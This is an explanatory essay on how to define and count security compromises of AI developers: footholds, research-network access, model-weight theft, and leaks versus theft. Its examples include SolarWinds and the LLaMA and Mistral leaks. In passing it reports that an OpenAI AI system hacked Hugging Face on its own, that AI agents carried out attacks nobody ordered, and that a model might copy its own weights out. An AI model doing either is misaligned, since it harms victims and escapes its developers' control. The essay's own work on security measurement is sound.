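# Defining what to count when estimating the compromise of AI developers

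## Why one developer can have many compromise probabilities

An estimate of compromise gives the frequency or probability of attackers gaining unauthorised access to an AI developer, meaning a firm that trains its own large models. "Frontier" developers train the most capable ones. A typical estimate, such as "this developer has a 10% chance of being compromised", means little unless the reader knows which event the estimator counted, at which firm and over what period.

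In March, an engineer at Larkspur, an invented AI developer, types her password into a fake login page, and an attacker takes control of her laptop. In May, the attacker uses credentials saved on the laptop to log in to a research server, spends two days looking through directories, and leaves. Larkspur's security team finds the traces that September. The logs cover the whole period and show no large transfer out, so the team concludes that the attacker took no model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

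People who agree on the facts can disagree about whether Larkspur was compromised that year. A security engineer can fairly say it was compromised from March, because an outsider controlled a company machine. The head of research might say it was compromised only from May, and would not have counted it at all if the attacker had stopped at the laptop. Someone concerned only with model theft will say it was not compromised. If each of them applied their own definition to many firms over many years, the security engineer would report a far higher probability than the person concerned with theft, and neither would be mistaken.

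Counts of real intrusions vary in the same way, sometimes over a much wider range. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, interviewed a security researcher at RAND, a US research organisation, about the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. The attackers, by most estimates a Russian espionage group, inserted a backdoor into the updates of a widely used piece of software, which reached 18,000 organisations. They then manually installed further malware at more than 200 of these, including Microsoft. The hack could be counted as one campaign, as more than 200 manual intrusions, or as 18,000 footholds if a dormant backdoor counts as a foothold.

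### What the weights are and where they sit

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well, and the weights are the final numbers. Producing the weights costs far more than using them. Nevo cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) once somebody has the weights. A thief still needs hardware and some knowledge of the model's architecture, but Nevo considered these requirements minor by comparison. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the safety guardrails through further training.

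*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the size of frontier models at terabytes. This makes bulk copying easier to notice, which is why Larkspur's team could draw any conclusion from its transfer logs.

Developers need the weights in more than one place. Training clusters, the banks of specialised chips on which a model learns, hold them during training. Inference servers must load them to answer users' requests. Researchers want copies to study. OpenAI has argued that models must be online to be useful, whether for services like ChatGPT or for research, and The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* notes that being online exposes them to attack. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, said that some weights still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to cut this back. At a firm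 that allows this, an attacker who gets into a researcher's laptop by phishing may find the weights already there, with almost nothing left to do to steal them.

### How an intrusion usually proceeds

More often, the attacker needs several steps to reach the target. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, which sorts them under fifteen goals. Initial access is getting into the network, persistence is keeping that access, and lateral movement is going from one system in the network to another. Collection is gathering the data of interest, and exfiltration is stealing it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes lateral movement as pivoting through multiple systems and accounts, sometimes with legitimate credentials and the network's own tools, which are harder to spot. Larkspur's attacker did this with the saved credentials, then stopped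 at what ATT&CK calls discovery, working out what was there.

Weights can have their own protections, which an attacker must still defeat after reaching the right server. Nevo mentioned encryption and storage inside a dedicated device. Developers also try to add to the steps an attacker must take to get that far. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls on the company's riskier research workloads, designed so that one compromised workload would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Where such controls work, fewer footholds lead to thefts, so counts of the two differ more.

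An employee who already has an account can skip the early steps of a theft, such as gaining a foothold. Thiergart's example was an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google. A count of outsiders' footholds or of stolen weights would miss that case, even though most people would say that Google lost something.

### Count, exposure, rate and probability

A count is the number of events that fit the definition. Exposure is how much could have been hit and for how long, usually measured in firm-years (one firm observed for one year). Dividing the count by the exposure gives a rate, the expected number of events per unit of exposure. A probability is the chance that at least one event happens in a stated period. Unlike a probability, a rate can exceed one, since a firm can lose three laptops in a year.

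Suppose an analyst watches ten firms like Larkspur for three years, which makes 30 firm-years. The counts below are invented.

| Event counted | Count in 30 firm-years | Rate per firm-year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 12 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Research network access | 3 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Weight exfiltration | 0 | 0 | 0%, taken at face value |

The last column comes from the standard conversion:

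p = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

Here exp(−x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. It gives the chance that no event happens, so subtracting it from one gives the chance of at least one. For footholds over one year, that is 1 − exp(−0.40 × 1), or 33%. The probability is lower than the rate because a firm hit twice adds two to the count of events but only one to the count of firms hit. Over three years, the same rate gives 1 − exp(−1.2), or about 70%, whereas adding 33% three times would give 99%.

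For rare events, the rate and the probability are nearly equal. A rate of 0.10, for example, gives a probability of 9.5%. Confusing the two therefore causes little error in estimates of weight theft, but a large error in estimates of footholds, which are more common.

The zero in the bottom row is consistent with a true weight exfiltration rate of zero, but also with a rate of 0.03 per firm-year, or about one theft every 33 firm-years. At that rate, the chance of seeing no thefts in 30 firm-years would be exp(−0.9), or 41%.

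The conversion holds only if the rate is constant and the events are independent, and neither is quite true here. OpenAI tightened its research environments in the summer of 2026, removing shared services that might be vulnerable and cutting standing privileges, so it is doubtful that a rate from its earlier years applies to later ones. Attackers change as well. Thiergart pointed to a case from May 2025 in which somebody used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel.

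Events are not independent when one cause produces several of them. If most of the analyst's twelve footholds came through a single poisoned update, as at SolarWinds, then the 30 firm-years contain much less information than they appear to. Nevo's calculation also assumes independence. In it, a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees gives them all full access to the weights. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. If the same bribe or ideology would turn several employees together, the chance of at least one leak is lower, though a leak could involve more people. The calculation also doesn't specify a period, so its result can't be compared with an annual figure.

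### The seven parts of an event definition

An event definition is the full rule for what goes into the count. It has seven parts.

- The stage is the point an intrusion must reach before it counts, such as foothold, research network access or weight exfiltration.
- The asset is what the attacker must reach or copy, for instance the complete weights of a current model.
- The actor is whoever carries out the intrusion: criminals, a state, an employee, or an AI model acting without instructions.
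- The victim is the firm or list of firms whose incidents count, with a rule for suppliers and cloud hosts.
- The unit is what the estimate is "per", which may be a firm-year, a campaign or a single attempt.
- The time window is the period covered, with a rule for which date puts an event inside it.
- The standard of proof is the evidence a suspected event needs before anyone counts it.

Several of these need to be written down even though they look obvious. Most people would have assumed the intruder was human until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own AI system had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. The victim can also be unclear. Anthropic's paper on confidential computing separates the owner of a model from the service provider that runs it, which may be a cloud company.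 If thieves copy the weights from the cloud company's machines, the developer's model has been stolen even though no one entered the developer's network. The asset may also be algorithmic insights, the know-how behind training, which a later RAND study examines. A developer can centralise weights on secured servers, but insights are also in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation. An estimate that covers "secrets" should therefore be higher than one that covers weights alone.

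The list also helps in reading published claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. This finding specifies the stage, the asset, the standard of proof and the end of the time window. It doesn't specify the actor or list the firms covered, so there is no measure of exposure with which to turn the zero into a rate. The same passage mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, so a count of footholds would already have been above zero.

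RAND, however, wrote in 2024 that there had already been one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral. This probably isn't a contradiction. A model leaks when someone authorized to hold it passes it on, but whether that is also theft depends on the definition.

### Who uses the estimates

Security teams use compromise probabilities to decide how much protection is enough. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), required an assessment of whether the company was highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal weights. The attackers in scope included criminal groups, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This defines the stage, asset and actor fairly well. The reviewers objected that the policy contained no quantitative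 threshold. The objection is fair, but a threshold such as "below 1%" would have been no use without the remaining parts of the definition.

Governments also want thresholds, for rules that apply to more than one company. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) lists policymakers among its intended users and cites nuclear power as an industry that moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment. It models attacks carried out with the help of AI, not attacks on AI developers, but its method can be used for both. It estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm follows. An analyst can break the probability of success down further into the probability of getting from each stage of an attack to the next.

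Insurers have worked on the definition the longest because their payouts depend on it. Carrier Management (2026) reports that they spent years settling what counts as a hack, and that firms including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are now reviewing their policies because AI agents have carried out attacks that no human directly ordered. An executive at the broker Aon said, in remarks reported by Insurance Times (2026), that insurers' pricing depends on past claims and 12-month policy periods. Insurers therefore count claims as events and policy-years as exposure. Larkspur's year might not appear in that data if the firm never claimed for the cost of investigating.

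Forecasters also need the definition because somebody has to settle the question afterwards. If people bet on "Will hackers compromise a frontier developer next year?" and a developer then has a year like Larkspur's, both sides can fairly claim to have won.

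## Choosing which stage of an intrusion to count

The stage is the sensible part of the definition to settle first, because it can change an estimate a hundredfold on the same facts. But two analysts told only to "count the footholds" could still get different totals. Footholds, research network access and weight exfiltration each need a test that someone can run against the logs, and analysts need to decide in advance how to count borderline cases.

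### Tests for the three stages

An attacker has a foothold after logging in to any of the firm's accounts, devices or services, or after running code on one of them that accepts commands from outside. The usual evidence is a successful login that the account's owner didn't make, or a malicious program that contacted its controller.

To count intrusions that reach the research network, the developer needs a written list of the systems on which it trains, stores or studies models. An intrusion counts if an outsider logged in to any of these systems or ran code there. The list includes inference servers, as well as a researcher's laptop while a model is saved on it. It excludes source code and chat systems unless the estimate covers secrets other than weights. The evidence is mostly login records and command histories.

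Weight exfiltration has happened once a copy of the weights is somewhere the developer doesn't control. Evidence can come from transfer logs that show terabytes leaving or from finding the model on someone else's server. Partial copies, leaks and insiders complicate this test and need their own rules.

| Case | Counts as |
|---|---|
| A filter blocks a phishing email | Nothing |
| An employee gives away a password, but a second login check stops the attacker | Nothing |
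| Someone steals a login token and never uses it | Nothing yet |
| An attacker takes over an account that the developer issued to a contractor | Foothold |
| An attacker breaches a supplier and goes no further | Nothing, unless the supplier holds the developer's models |
| An attacker inside the firm finds a research server but can't log in | Foothold |
| An attacker moves weights to another machine inside the firm | Research network access |

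The top row separates an encounter rate, which is how often attacks reach a target, from an incident rate, which is how often they succeed. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, reserve the word "incident" for a successful attack. They describe a trial in which 50 people used monitored laptops for four months, and 38% of them encountered malware that would have infected their laptops without anti-malware software. The 38% is therefore an encounter rate, and a count of footholds should leave those cases out. Staff at a well-known AI developer probably encounter attacks all the time, but how often they do reflects the attackers' interest more than the firm's defences.

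It makes sense to list exposed credentials separately and to count a foothold only when somebody logs in with one. The unused token is therefore left out, although the thief could have logged in with it at any moment. (A token is a string of characters that lets a browser or program log in without a password.) If exposed credentials counted as footholds, they would far outnumber everything else in the count. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecoms company, found that at the median organisation about 4% of the accounts scanned had passwords that were already compromised. At that rate, a firm with 2,000 accounts would have about 80 "footholds" on an ordinary day.

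The rule for suppliers also makes a large difference to the count, because third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches that Verizon studied. An attack on one supplier can reach many of its clients. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) notes that an analyst can record such a breach as a single event or as a set of linked events at the clients, and considers the set the richer description. A rate per developer has to use the set, which should include a client only if the attacker got into that client's systems or took its models.

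Fake employees are harder to assign to a stage. North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs, and Verizon puts their number, very roughly, in the low thousands. Other researchers have seen them move towards AI jobs. Such a worker logs in with an account that the firm issued, so nothing in the logs looks like a break-in. It still seems right to count a foothold from the first login, because the firm authorised the person named on the application and someone else is using the account.

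### How far the counts fall

The SolarWinds campaign is an unusually clear example of how the number of affected organisations falls from one stage of an intrusion to the next. The attackers altered Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent out the backdoor in ordinary, digitally signed updates in the spring of 2020. The backdoor waited for up to two weeks on each new machine, then sent the attackers enough information to identify whose network it was in. They picked the organisations they wanted, sent more tools to those networks, and continued the intrusions by hand. They left most of the others alone. The campaign came to light only in December 2020, when the security firm FireEye investigated the theft of its own hacking tools and traced the break-in to Orion.

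By the test above, the attackers didn't gain a foothold at all 18,000 recipients. SolarWinds later pointed out that some customers never installed the update and others ran it on servers with no internet connection. Far fewer had attackers working inside their networks. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That May, SolarWinds estimated fewer than 100 customers, well below Nevo's figure of more than 200 organisations. The totals may differ because the same group also broke into some victims by other routes. By any of these counts, the attackers went on to the next stage at roughly 1% of recipients or fewer.

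Even fewer organizations are known to have lost something comparable to model weights. FireEye lost its security-testing tools, and Microsoft found that the attackers had viewed and downloaded some of its source code. An AI developer that installed the compromised SolarWinds update on a connected server would have had to report a foothold, but most likely no later stage of the intrusion.

Official and industry statistics fall by very different amounts from one stage of an intrusion to the next. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, asked businesses about the previous 12 months. The *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024), from the White House budget office (OMB), covers US federal agencies in the 2023 fiscal year. The table lists both alongside SolarWinds and Verizon's cases.

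| Data | Wider count | Narrower count | Wider ÷ narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 18,000 customers received the backdoor | 100 to 200 had attackers go further | 90 to 180 |
| UK businesses | 43% had a breach or attack | 3% had a cyber crime other than phishing | 14 |
| US federal agencies | 32,211 incidents | 11 major incidents | About 2,900 |
| Verizon | 31,861 incidents | 22,625 confirmed breaches | 1.4 |

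Using any one of these ratios to estimate thefts from the number of footholds at AI developers would be a mistake, because each divides a different broad count by a different narrow one.

The UK figure of 43% is closer to an encounter rate than to a rate of footholds, because the survey counts any "breach or attack", including phishing attempts. Of the businesses that reported a breach or attack, 51% had experienced only phishing. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive case at £0. DSIT and Home Office also estimate that 19% of businesses were victims of a cyber crime, but nearly all of those were victims of phishing crimes, and the figure excluding phishing is 3%. AI developers resemble large businesses more than they do the typical small UK firm, and large businesses reported higher rates of both, with 69% having a breach or attack and 48% a cyber crime. All of these figures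 omit incidents that businesses didn't notice or didn't want to report.

A different problem with the federal total is that much of it involves no attacker. The largest category, with 12,261 cases, is "improper usage", where an authorised user breaks the agency's rules. Another 3,135 cases involve lost or stolen equipment. Agencies must also report an event if they still can't tell whether it was malicious after investigating it for 72 hours. OMB placed about 98% of the reports in its two "baseline" levels, which cover unsubstantiated or inconsequential events.

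The label "major" measures how seriously the government takes an event, which is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show how far an intruder got. At least two of the 11 major incidents were not deep intrusions. In one, a state-backed group gained only a foothold. It phished an employee in the Treasury's Office of Inspector General and held the account for about 15 hours, without reaching any information resources or trying to move to other systems. The other had no intruder. The Internal Revenue Service accidentally published tax forms that it had already published by accident the year before.

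Verizon's definitions look most like two stages of an intrusion. An incident compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, while a breach is an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Breaches make up 71% of incidents, but that isn't the chance that a foothold turns into a theft. Some incidents involve no foothold, such as a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist writing in Verizon's report, also explains that an attack enters the data only if it succeeds and someone notices and reports it. The percentage also depends on Verizon's quality rules, which require at least seven recorded details for most incidents, although confirmed breaches can be included with fewer.

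The share of incidents that are breaches also varies greatly between sectors. Verizon counted 3,809 incidents in finance, of which 1,300 (34%) were breaches, and 1,302 in education, of which 1,252 (96%) were breaches. The two sectors probably notice and report different things, since it is hard to believe that attackers who get into a university are nearly three times as likely to take data as those who get into a bank.

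### The threshold changes the trend as well

Counts of the more common events, such as footholds, can be used to track research network access and theft only if the proportion of events that lead to those later stages stays the same. If it did, a doubling of footholds would suggest that access and theft had doubled too, even if nobody could see them. However, there is good evidence from other areas of security that such proportions change.

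Wheatley and colleagues studied 1,713 US breaches of personal data between January 2005 and September 2017, each of more than 10,000 records. For breaches by outside hackers, they fitted growth rates for those above several minimum sizes.

| Minimum size | Hacking breaches | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records | 623 | 8% |
| 100,000 records | 242 | 11% |
| 1 million records | 88 | 19% |
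| 10 million records | 41 | 17% |

Over nearly 13 years, growth of 8% a year compounds to slightly less than a threefold rise, and growth of 19% to roughly a tenfold rise. The difference between those two rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), although the largest size category, above 10 million records, has only 41 cases. Breaches of all kinds above 50,000 records, including lost laptops and accidental disclosures, showed no significant growth. Someone could therefore have used the same database to argue that breaches were stable, growing slowly or growing fast.

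The reason is that the mix of sizes changed. The study describes sizes with a Pareto distribution, a standard formula for quantities with a few enormous values:

Pr(size > x) = (x / u)^(−α)

Here u is the smallest size in the data, and a lower α means that very large breaches make up more of the total. For hacking, α fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. With α at 0.65, the formula gives a 5% chance that a breach is more than 100 times the minimum size; with α at 0.35, it gives a 20% chance. Anyone who measured the ratio of large breaches to all breaches in the early years and applied it to the later years would have been wrong by a factor of four.

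These thresholds concern size rather than stage, but the federal figures show the same problem with severity thresholds. Between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the total number of incidents rose by about 10%. Incidents that OMB rated "low" or higher, which excludes the baseline levels, fell by 23%, from 492 to 379, while those rated "medium" or higher rose from 1 to 31. OMB warns against reading a change in risk into the data, and the agencies attributed the overall rise mainly to better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they tracked events.

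In the UK's information and communication sector, 69% of businesses had a breach or attack one year and 63% the next, which DSIT and the Home Office treat as no real change. Over the same period, the proportion that experienced a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22%. The two departments suggest that defences against the more serious attacks may be getting stronger. If so, a count of attempts would not have shown the improvement.

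### Common events or important ones

The case for counting footholds is that there are enough of them to measure. The invented counts from 30 firm-years are 12 footholds, three cases of research network access and no thefts. If the events are independent, the standard 95% interval for the foothold rate runs from 0.21 to 0.70 per firm-year, which is wide, but a security team could plan with it. The interval for research network access runs from 0.02 to 0.29, and the one for theft runs from zero to 0.12. The theft estimate is not very useful, because it allows for anything from no thefts ever to one every eight firm-years.

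Waiting won't soon produce enough weight thefts to work with. If the true rate were 0.01 per firm-year and the world had ten frontier developers, they would suffer one theft a decade on average. An analyst who wanted ten thefts would need to wait a century, and by then both the developers and their attackers would have changed.

However, a foothold can matter very little. The Treasury incident, in which an intruder had access to one account for 15 hours, would count the same as the first day of a successful theft of weights. Counting footholds also makes firms that look for them appear less secure. A developer that installs better monitoring will report more footholds, as the federal agencies did, while a developer with no monitoring can report none. A board that rewarded its security team for a falling count would give the team a reason to monitor less.

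The best reply in favor of counting footholds comes from nuclear safety. Wheatley and colleagues point to the two Fukushima power stations that the 2011 tsunami hit. Daiichi lost all power, while Daini happened to keep one external power line and escaped a complete blackout. A record of disasters alone would count nothing against Daini, and Wheatley and colleagues ask whether it was better or just lucky. Nuclear engineers therefore study near misses and estimate how likely each was to have become an accident. On this view, a case in which an attacker got into a developer's network and gave up is evidence about the risk of theft, and it would be a waste to discard it because no weights were stolen.

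This is a good argument for recording footholds, but they vary too much in seriousness for a single total to be of much use, even if it is easy to estimate. How near a miss each one was depends on what the attacker could have reached from the first account. Verizon examined maps of the accounts and permissions inside organisations and found that at 16% of the organisations, an attacker with low-level access had an 80% or better chance of reaching a key administrator's account or a critical part of the infrastructure. These routes were calculated, and nobody had necessarily taken them. A foothold at one of those organisations is close to a disaster, while the security team at an organisation with good internal barriers may be able to deal with one in a morning.

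Weight theft has the opposite fault. It is the event that most people worry about, but the recorded count is zero or close to it, and a careful thief may have gone undetected. Anyone who counts only theft will have to rely on expert judgement or on multiplying together estimates for the earlier stages, which introduces its own errors.

Research network access looks like a natural middle stage to count, because it is rarer than a foothold and much harder to dismiss. But its significance depends on how each developer has arranged its systems. One may keep its training clusters behind separate accounts and approvals, while at another an ordinary company login opens most of them. The significance can also change within a firm. If a developer splits its research systems into sealed compartments, an attacker who gets into one compartment still counts, even though that access is far less useful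 than it was before the split. The measure therefore works better for tracking one developer over time than for ranking several, and even then somebody has to record when the layout changes.

### Counting all three

One compromise is to record all three stages and publish a count for each. Larkspur's counts for the year would then be one foothold, one case of research network access and no thefts. This would settle the disagreement between the security engineer, the head of research and the person worried about theft.

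The federal major incidents are a fair test of this, with "sensitive system" standing in for the research network and "data out" for stolen weights. The Treasury phishing case is easy to classify, because the attackers gained a foothold but neither reached a sensitive system nor took data out. In another case, attackers broke into two contractors that held information for the Department of Health and Human Services. OMB reports no evidence that they entered the department's own networks, but they may have taken the personal information of 1.88 million people. That case counts as no foothold but possible data out. The accidental release of tax forms involved no intruder, but data definitely got out.

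An intruder can reach a later stage without going through an earlier one, so the counts don't always nest. For example, someone could steal a developer's weights from a cloud host without gaining a foothold in the developer's own network. A log that records only the deepest stage reached would wrongly imply that foothold, so each incident needs a separate record of whether each stage occurred.

An estimate should also give the number of incidents whose stage is unknown, alongside the three counts. OMB had 229 reports with too little information to rate. Verizon treats unknown details as unmeasured and excludes them from its percentages. That is defensible for a general survey of crime, but for AI developers it could hide the worst cases, because a skilled attacker who reaches the weights is also more likely to have wiped the logs.

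Dividing the count for one stage by the count for an earlier stage probably overstates the fraction of intruders who advance. With 12 footholds and three cases of research network access, the result is a quarter, but shallow intrusions are missed more often than deep ones. An intruder who stays in one mailbox for a day may never be noticed, while one who reaches a training cluster leaves more traces, and investigators will then work backwards and find the foothold as well. A very stealthy group of deep intruders would push the error the other way, and we can't tell from the counts alone which effect is larger.

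Reporting three figures also lets people choose which one to quote. Someone who wants to alarm readers will quote the footholds, and a company's press office will quote the thefts. The remedy is to name the main stage before collecting any data and to print the other two figures beside it. On that condition, reporting all three is worthwhile. It adds little work, because a competent investigation tries to find out how far the attacker got anyway. An analyst can also ignore two of the columns later, but can't recreate them if they were never recorded. Reporting all three still doesn't resolve the problem of the zero in the last column.

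### Matching the stage to the decision

A firm should mainly count footholds when deciding on everyday security spending, such as how many investigators to hire or whether to replace passwords with hardware keys. Each foothold takes staff time however far the intruder gets, and a firm with several a year may be able to tell within a few years whether a change has helped. The firm should record any change in its monitoring, so that nobody mistakes better detection for worse security. Footholds are also a suitable main count for an insurer that pays for investigations, for much the same reasons.

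Counting intrusions that reach the research network suits a developer that is deciding whether its internal barriers are good enough for the next, more valuable model. The developer needs to know whether an attacker who has taken over one employee's account can reach the network where the models are kept. Real intrusions will be few, so the developer will have to rely on tests in which hired attackers start from an ordinary account. The results of those tests should be recorded separately because the tests are not real intrusions.

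A government that wants to know whether a rival state could obtain a frontier model should count weight exfiltration, even though the estimate will be uncertain, because a foothold rate, however precise, does not measure theft of the weights. A developer deciding whether it can safely train a model that would be dangerous if stolen should also count exfiltration. Its estimate will be mostly judgement, and it should present the estimate as a range.

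Forecasters also need an event that outsiders can check. A developer might never announce that an intruder had spent two days on a research server, so a question about research network access could resolve to "no" just because the developer kept quiet. A question about publicly confirmed weight theft is easier to resolve, as long as forecasters understand that they are predicting the confirmation as well as the theft.

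## Deciding what counts as theft of model weights

Anyone forecasting whether model weights will be stolen next year needs to know whether any have been stolen already, and that depends on whether a leak counts as theft. RAND counted one case, or arguably two, but these were leaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts zero cases, but it includes only theft in that count. The report lists theft and leakage separately when it warns that outsiders could obtain closed models "through theft or leakage" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

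### Two models that leaked

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, in February 2023. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered outsiders their newest models only through an app or a programming interface, but Meta let researchers apply to download the weights. It approved applications case by case, under a licence for noncommercial research. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after the first requests came in. A torrent lets users download files from each other without a central server.

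Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended sharing models with researchers. Meta also appears to have asked websites to take copies down, and one request described an upload as copyright infringement. In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter to Mark Zuckerberg that June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put "leak" in quotation marks. They thought Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little Meta had done to protect it.

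The Mistral leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its prompt format matched that of Mistral, a French AI company, and people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". (Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on less powerful computers.) Some suspected that Mistral itself had uploaded the model, since it was known for releasing models with little publicity.

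A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said the upload was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, Mensch seems not to have demanded a takedown. He left a comment under the upload suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

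RAND's "arguably" presumably refers to the Mistral leak. RAND was counting leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, and Mensch made the leaked model sound outdated. But The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. On one benchmark, it beat every language model except GPT-4.

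### Telling a leak from a theft

The simplest rule is to classify an unauthorised copy by its source. It is a theft if someone takes the weights without permission from systems that the developer controls or that a cloud host runs for it, and a leak if the developer gave a copy to somebody outside and the copy spread from there. By this rule, both LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked. The earlier test for weight exfiltration, a copy somewhere the developer doesn't control, needs the words "without permission" because otherwise every download that Meta approved would count.

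A rule based on the culprit's honesty would be harder to apply. Meta's statement doesn't establish whether LLaMA's uploader was an approved researcher or had lied to get access. The employee of Mistral's customer may have betrayed their employer much as an engineer who steals weights betrays a developer. Looking only at where the copy came from avoids both questions, but it has one awkward result. If hackers had broken into an approved university and copied LLaMA, this rule would class Meta's loss as a leak, even though the university had plainly suffered a theft. The analyst should record the break-in as well.

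The main reason to separate theft from leaks is that they have different causes. The rate of theft depends on the attackers and the developer's security, while the rate of leaks depends largely on how many people the developer trusts with a copy. Nevo's calculation for employees with access to the weights also works for outside recipients. If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of passing the model on, 20 early customers give a 2% chance of at least one leak, and 1,000 approved researchers give a 63% chance. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, which an analyst would also need to know. A developer that never hands out its weights can't have leaks of this kind, so LLaMA is poor evidence about its risk.

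The distinction between leaks and thefts matters much less to someone worried about misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights once they are public. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the model can post it elsewhere. A government that wants to know whether a rival state could obtain a frontier model should therefore count both leaks and thefts.

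A developer may also publish its weights on purpose. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists this alongside theft as a way for weights to reach outsiders. Grouping the two makes sense when the concern is what people could do with the model, but publication isn't a security failure. RAND leaves public models out of its study because there is no value in securing particular copies of them.

### Which copies count

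The rules below are suited to estimating how often thieves obtain a usable frontier model. An analyst with another purpose might choose different rules, but would still need one for every row.

| Copy | Does it count as weight theft? |
|---|---|
| Part of the weights | Only if the thief can run the model from it |
| Checkpoint from unfinished training | Yes, if only the cheaper last stages are missing, or if it already beats every public model |
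| Old model | Yes, if it still beats every public model |
| Unreleased model | Yes, on the same terms as a released one |
| Encrypted copy without the key | Not until the thief can decrypt it |
| Copy made by an employee | Yes, once it leaves the developer's control |
| Copy made by the model itself | Yes, once it leaves the developer's control, with the model listed as the actor |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy is "far less valuable" than a full one, but does not show it. RAND treated the usefulness of partial weights as an open question. The assumption is plausible because a language model passes its calculations through many layers in turn and won't work properly if half of them are missing.

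Counting any fraction of the weights would also give odd results. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary access to OpenAI's service to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models, which are tables that convert tokens into numbers. These tables are only a small part of the weights, and few people would say that the researchers had stolen the models. But a rule that counted every fragment would include their work, and the public count of thefts would arguably no longer be zero.

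It is better to define theft of model weights by whether the copy performs about as well as the original. A threshold such as "90% of the file" looks more objective, but it could miss a copy that is much smaller than the original and still works well, as Mistral's quantised model did. If a thief takes a model in pieces, the pieces count as one theft once the thief has enough of them to run it.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training. Checkpoints are worth little in the first week but are nearly the finished model by the last day, so any yes-or-no rule about which thefts to count will be somewhat arbitrary. A sensible rule is to count the theft of any checkpoint saved at or after the end of pretraining, the long, expensive run in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. After pretraining, developers use further techniques, known as post-training,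 to make the model more capable and teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as typically cheap, although it can improve a model a great deal. A thief who takes a fully pretrained model therefore lacks only the cheaper part of training, and may have no safety training to remove. However, Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from post-training. If developers start to spend most of their computing budget there, the point in training from which a stolen model counts as theft should move later.

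Comparing a model with the best public model is a better way to judge whether it still matters than looking at its age, which the Mistral leak shows is a poor guide. Bengio and colleagues reported an estimate that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Somebody who steals a two-year-old model therefore probably gains little that they couldn't download for free. The comparison should use the best public model on the date of the copying, so that a theft still counts if somebody publishes a better model a few months later.

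A definition limited to released models would leave out the ones a rival might want most, since developers usually test their newest model for some time before releasing it. However, outsiders would struggle to confirm the theft of an unreleased model. Many users of a popular chatbot might recognise its answers if a stolen copy turned up online, but hardly anyone outside the developer could recognise a model it had never released.

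If someone steals an encrypted copy of the weights without the key, the case should go on a separate list, because the thief keeps the file and might obtain the key years later. To put a case on that list, the developer needs evidence that the key stayed safe. If it can't tell, it should record the case as "unknown".

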